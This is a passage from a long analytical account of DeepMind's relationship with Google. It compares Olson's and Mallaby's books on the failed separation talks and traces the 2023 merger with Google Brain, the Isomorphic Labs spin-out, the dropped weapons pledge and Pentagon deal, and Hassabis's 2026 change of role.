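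Better objections to the founders' plan are that taking AGI away from one corporation would not necessarily have put it in the hands of humanity, and that it would have left Hassabis with a great deal of power. According to Olson, Musk told OpenAI's staff that Page thought Hassabis worked for him, but that Hassabis worked only for himself. Altman later argued to Hassabis over dinner that DeepMind's secrecy gave dangerous control to the one person running it. Musk and Altman led a competing laboratory and were hardly neutral, but the outside directors and trustees would still have needed real power over the founders as well as over Google.

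DeepMind had also done less about ethics than its public statements suggested. Olson found that when the company had nearly a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics, and only two had doctorates and did academic research on it. DeepMind had said the team would grow to twenty-five within a year, but it reached only about fifteen. A former manager blamed the leadership's preoccupation with leaving Google. Some employees wondered whether the founders simply wanted to spend Google's money on AGI while keeping control for themselves.

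### Comparing Olson's and Mallaby's accounts

Many of Olson's unnamed sources were former DeepMind employees. They could describe what the founders told staff and how staff reacted, but most would not have been present when Hassabis met Page or Pichai. Some of the evidence is second-hand, such as the claim that Pichai personally signed the $15 billion term sheet.

Mallaby had much better access to Hassabis, whom he interviewed for more than thirty hours, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). He also used internal documents. This probably makes his book more reliable on the sequence of drafts and meetings. But Hassabis still worked for Pichai at the time of the interviews, so he had reasons to be tactful about Pichai. *Book review* judges most of the book carefully researched and lists only minor errors, such as misnaming an Oxford institute.

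Olson and Mallaby agree that the founders hired lawyers and bankers, Google accepted terms in writing, the staff heard about the plan in Scotland, and the separation never happened. But Olson puts the $15 billion term sheet before the Scottish trip, while Mallaby puts it after, in 2018. Olson may have combined two term sheets into one.

Her chronology is also imprecise elsewhere. She writes that when the founders planned their board, Page was chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai was Google's head of products, but Pichai gave up that job when Alphabet was created. Mallaby's dates are probably more accurate.

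The order of events affects how much blame each side deserves. In Olson's version, Google made a written commitment, let DeepMind's staff believe in it for years and then withdrew it during the pandemic. In Mallaby's version, two of the most powerful people in the group had objected seven months before Aviemore, so the founders had plenty of warning when they told their staff that DeepMind was leaving.

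Neither side has published the term sheets, so outsiders cannot check who signed them, whether any parts were binding, or whether the $15 billion depended on a final vote by Alphabet's board. If it did, Google could have backed out without breaking its word.

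## DeepMind's absorption into Google and the turn to influence from inside

Google began taking over parts of DeepMind while the two sides were still discussing a separation. It started with health software, which the founders had hoped would help pay for an independent company, and in 2023 it merged the whole laboratory with Google Brain. Hassabis gained considerable authority inside Google along the way, and he came to think that using it was a better way to make AGI safe than the legal structures he had spent years negotiating.

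### DeepMind Health and the review council

On 8 November 2018 Google revealed that it was creating a health division, Google Health. The announcement that DeepMind Health would join it came five days later. Hodson learned from freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind would not say when the merger discussions had begun.

Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. But hospitals that had chosen to deal with DeepMind would now depend on Google to keep DeepMind's promise. They would also lose the Independent Review Panel, which DeepMind thought unlikely to suit a global service. Employees at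 DeepMind Health were angry, and people close to the team expected more of them to leave.

The transfer resembled half of the split that Pichai proposed during the talks. Google got the health products, but the laboratory never became separate.

After the talks ended in 2021, DeepMind's work came under Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of Google executives. Such a council can be useful because its members understand the products and are senior enough to delay a launch. But executives who work for Google's chief executive are in a weak position to stop something he wants.

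### The accounts and the merger with Google Brain

OpenAI, a much smaller company than Google, released the first popular chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Google already had two large AI laboratories, and the technology behind ChatGPT came partly from its own researchers, who in 2017 had published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network that most chatbots use.

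The first formal change was in Alphabet's accounts, which included DeepMind in Other Bets, alongside businesses such as Waymo and Verily, until the end of 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet counted DeepMind among its "unallocated corporate costs", which also cover finance, legal work and philanthropy. In its quarterly filing, Alphabet (2023) attributed the change to DeepMind's "increasing collaboration" with the rest of the group. Alphabet had announced the change with the previous quarter's results, before the merger with Google Brain, so it did not result from the merger.

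The change made DeepMind's spending harder for investors to see. Unallocated costs rose from $338 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $3.3 billion a year later, but most of the increase came from redundancies and office closures. Alphabet has since renamed the category "Alphabet-level activities", which include the cost of developing its general AI models, according to its *FAQs and General Information*.

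The new accounting did not affect who owned DeepMind or who could dismiss its directors. DeepMind's British companies continued to file their own accounts, which show more than $7.8 billion of revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet. In 2016 Alphabet's managers had offered to make DeepMind an Alphabet company with its own profit and loss account. But the change in accounting is good evidence that by 2023 they saw the laboratory as a shared expense, like the legal department.

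On 20 April 2023, Pichai announced the merger of DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff, he wrote that the unit needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". A vice-president of product joined his leadership team, and researchers would work closely with the managers of Google's products. The same day, Alphabet confirmed in *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023) that it would also report the merged unit's costs under the corporate heading.

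Hassabis's note also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind early and led much of its research, would run the board. Hassabis, Legg, Kavukcuoglu and two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani, would choose its members from across the merged organization. The board was meant to coordinate two groups of scientists who had often worked on similar problems. It had no outside members and, unlike the 2014 ethics board, no stated role in deciding how Google could use AGI.

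Google then moved more of its AI work under Hassabis. In April 2024 Pichai put Google DeepMind in charge of building models and transferred the Responsible AI teams to it, as MSPoweruser's *Google announces merging DeepMind and Research teams* reported. That October it also took over the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT. This made DeepMind, which had once advertised its distance from Google's products, responsible for one of the most important of them. Pichai argued in a memo, quoted in TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*, that the move would get new models into the app faster.

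### Why Isomorphic Labs could become a separate company

Alphabet made a separate company out of DeepMind's research only a few months after refusing to release DeepMind itself. Isomorphic Labs (2021) announced its creation in November 2021. It would use AI to discover drugs, building on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, reported that Hassabis would lead the for-profit company "in its initial phase". He was still leading it five years later.

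Alphabet most likely allowed this because Google's main business did not need Isomorphic. One objection to releasing DeepMind had been its importance to that business. People familiar with the dispute recall that Alphabet executives, including Porat, also objected that DeepMind had only one customer, Google, while Waymo could expect to sell to the public and to other companies. Neither objection applied to Isomorphic, which could sell to drug companies.

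Isomorphic was also a conventional investment. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the American firm Thrive Capital, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). Alphabet and two of its investment arms, GV and CapitalG, also took part. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reports that this was the company's second round of outside capital, with new backers including state funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain. These investors could buy shares, which DeepMind could not have offered if it had become a company limited by guarantee.

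Isomorphic was much closer to the "Alphabet company" that Google offered DeepMind in 2016 than to the global interest company. It called itself a subsidiary of Alphabet when it named its first managers, and Alphabet did not have to give up control of AGI or make a large grant to a charity to create it. Hassabis had shown that Alphabet would accept a separate company if it could make money and did not take away anything Google depended on.

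### Trust and a seat at the table

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, has quoted two remarks that show how much Hassabis's thinking changed. One is "Safety isn't about governance structures". In the other, Hassabis describes redirecting the energy that had gone into the "trustless negotiation" with Google into creating real trust. On this view, no contract can settle in advance what a company should do with a technology that does not exist yet, so it is better to take part in the decision when it comes, with colleagues who trust you enough to listen.

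Suleyman came to a similar conclusion, although he had pushed harder than anyone for the ethics board. Both men had seen years of legal work fail, so their doubts about governance structures are understandable. But Hassabis went on to lead AI at Google and Suleyman at Microsoft, and people in such jobs have an interest in believing that what matters is having good people in them.

A better argument for Hassabis's view than the failure of the talks is that Google would have kept Google Brain, along with its own computers and data, if DeepMind had left. It could have tried to build AGI there without asking DeepMind's directors or trustees for anything. After the merger, Hassabis ran both groups and could influence the safety testing of every major model Google built. By November 2024 he was so powerful that Olson told Keen On America he might become Google's next chief executive, a possibility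 she had heard about from former executives of both companies.

Hassabis still supports some formal oversight. In a 2026 essay he proposed a standards body within the US government, modelled on the organization that regulates American stockbrokers, to test the most advanced models. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body could later coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Like the independent directors DeepMind had asked for, it would check Google from outside, but it would also apply to Google's competitors and would not require Google to give up a laboratory.

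Olson is far less optimistic about working from inside a large company. In the same interview, she argued that Hassabis and Altman both began with humanitarian aims but found that building AGI cost more than they could raise alone. They turned to Google and Microsoft for money, and their laboratories became "de facto product arms" of those companies. Olson thinks neither man intended this. She blames "the force of gravity around big tech companies", which she thinks overcame both their ideals and their plans for governance.

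By August 2026 Hassabis was using similar language as praise, telling staff that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google". Olson's account leaves out some of what DeepMind got in return. Google paid for AlphaFold, which DeepMind gave to scientists for free and which won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Her argument is strongest on control, because the founders had wanted a veto and Hassabis had only influence.

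### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon deal

Military work is a good test of that influence, because Google had accepted a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology when it bought the company. Google as a whole adopted a similar rule in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. Its AI Principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed both commitments in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote the accompanying post. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles still referred to human oversight, international law and human rights, but Google would now weigh each project against these general standards instead of excluding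 some kinds of work outright.

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan's *Fortune* article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contained some restrictions, but Kirsch publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words".

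Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, had tried for months to prevent the deal. By his own account, he organized a petition to Dean, then Google's chief scientist, that more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed. Dean agreed to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival lab in a dispute with the Pentagon over similar restrictions. Turner also proposed a review body headed by Dean, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two members of the policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it before Google signed. He resigned in June.

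According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that the company's principles had not changed. Turner pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the removal of the weapons ban. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google could answer that allowing all lawful uses is different from building a weapon and that the contract's restrictions addressed the worst cases, but that is a much weaker assurance than the founders got in 2014.

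Nobody outside Google knows whether Hassabis argued against the Pentagon deal in private. If he did, Google overruled its most senior AI executive on an issue he had made a condition of selling his company. If he supported the deal, his influence inside Google worked as intended, but it protected only the principles he still held. A binding contract would have been useful in either case, because Google would have needed someone else's agreement to change it.

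An independent DeepMind might still have worked with the Pentagon. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed similar agreements, according to Nolan. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. The directors of an independent DeepMind could have chosen to accept those consequences, but as part of Google, DeepMind could only try to persuade Pichai to accept them on behalf of the whole company.

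By then, some of DeepMind's staff had concluded that persuasion was not enough. In May 2026 a group in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI laboratory. They were angry about the 2025 change to the principles, and the Pentagon deal prompted them to act. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The founders had never openly threatened Google with a mass departure, but their employees were now seeking bargaining power through a union.

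### The August 2026 change of leadership

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Google did not appoint another chief executive of DeepMind.

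In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented this as Hassabis's choice. Hassabis wrote that he believed AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence how it turned out. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside work.

Google also had commercial reasons to want a change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch date and was still unreleased, and Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Two of its best-known researchers had left in a single week in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and Jumper went to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases and was good at handling Google's internal politics. Kavukcuoglu told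 staff that his main focus would be delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. None of this suggests that Google removed Hassabis over a safety dispute. By December Google had released Gemini 4, which was among the strongest models available.

Dean, whose departure was announced the same day, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (an American company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders) that would automate scientific and engineering research. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Dean told *The New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom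 with Google's support, but they had asked to take an entire laboratory with them. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

Three DeepMind engineers told *Fortune* that the new arrangement shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought DeepMind was losing some of its independence by no longer having its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many people were upset about losing "some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

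Google rejected this description. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis was taking on a larger role in science and long-term strategy, and would stay in London with much of the unit's leadership. DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Hassabis's responsibilities became broader, since the chief scientist of Alphabet can advise on AI across the group. But in their messages to staff, both he and Pichai said he would advise DeepMind's leaders, and neither mentioned any decision that would need his consent. The person running the laboratory now reports to Pichai, who might disagree if Hassabis thought a future system was too dangerous to release.
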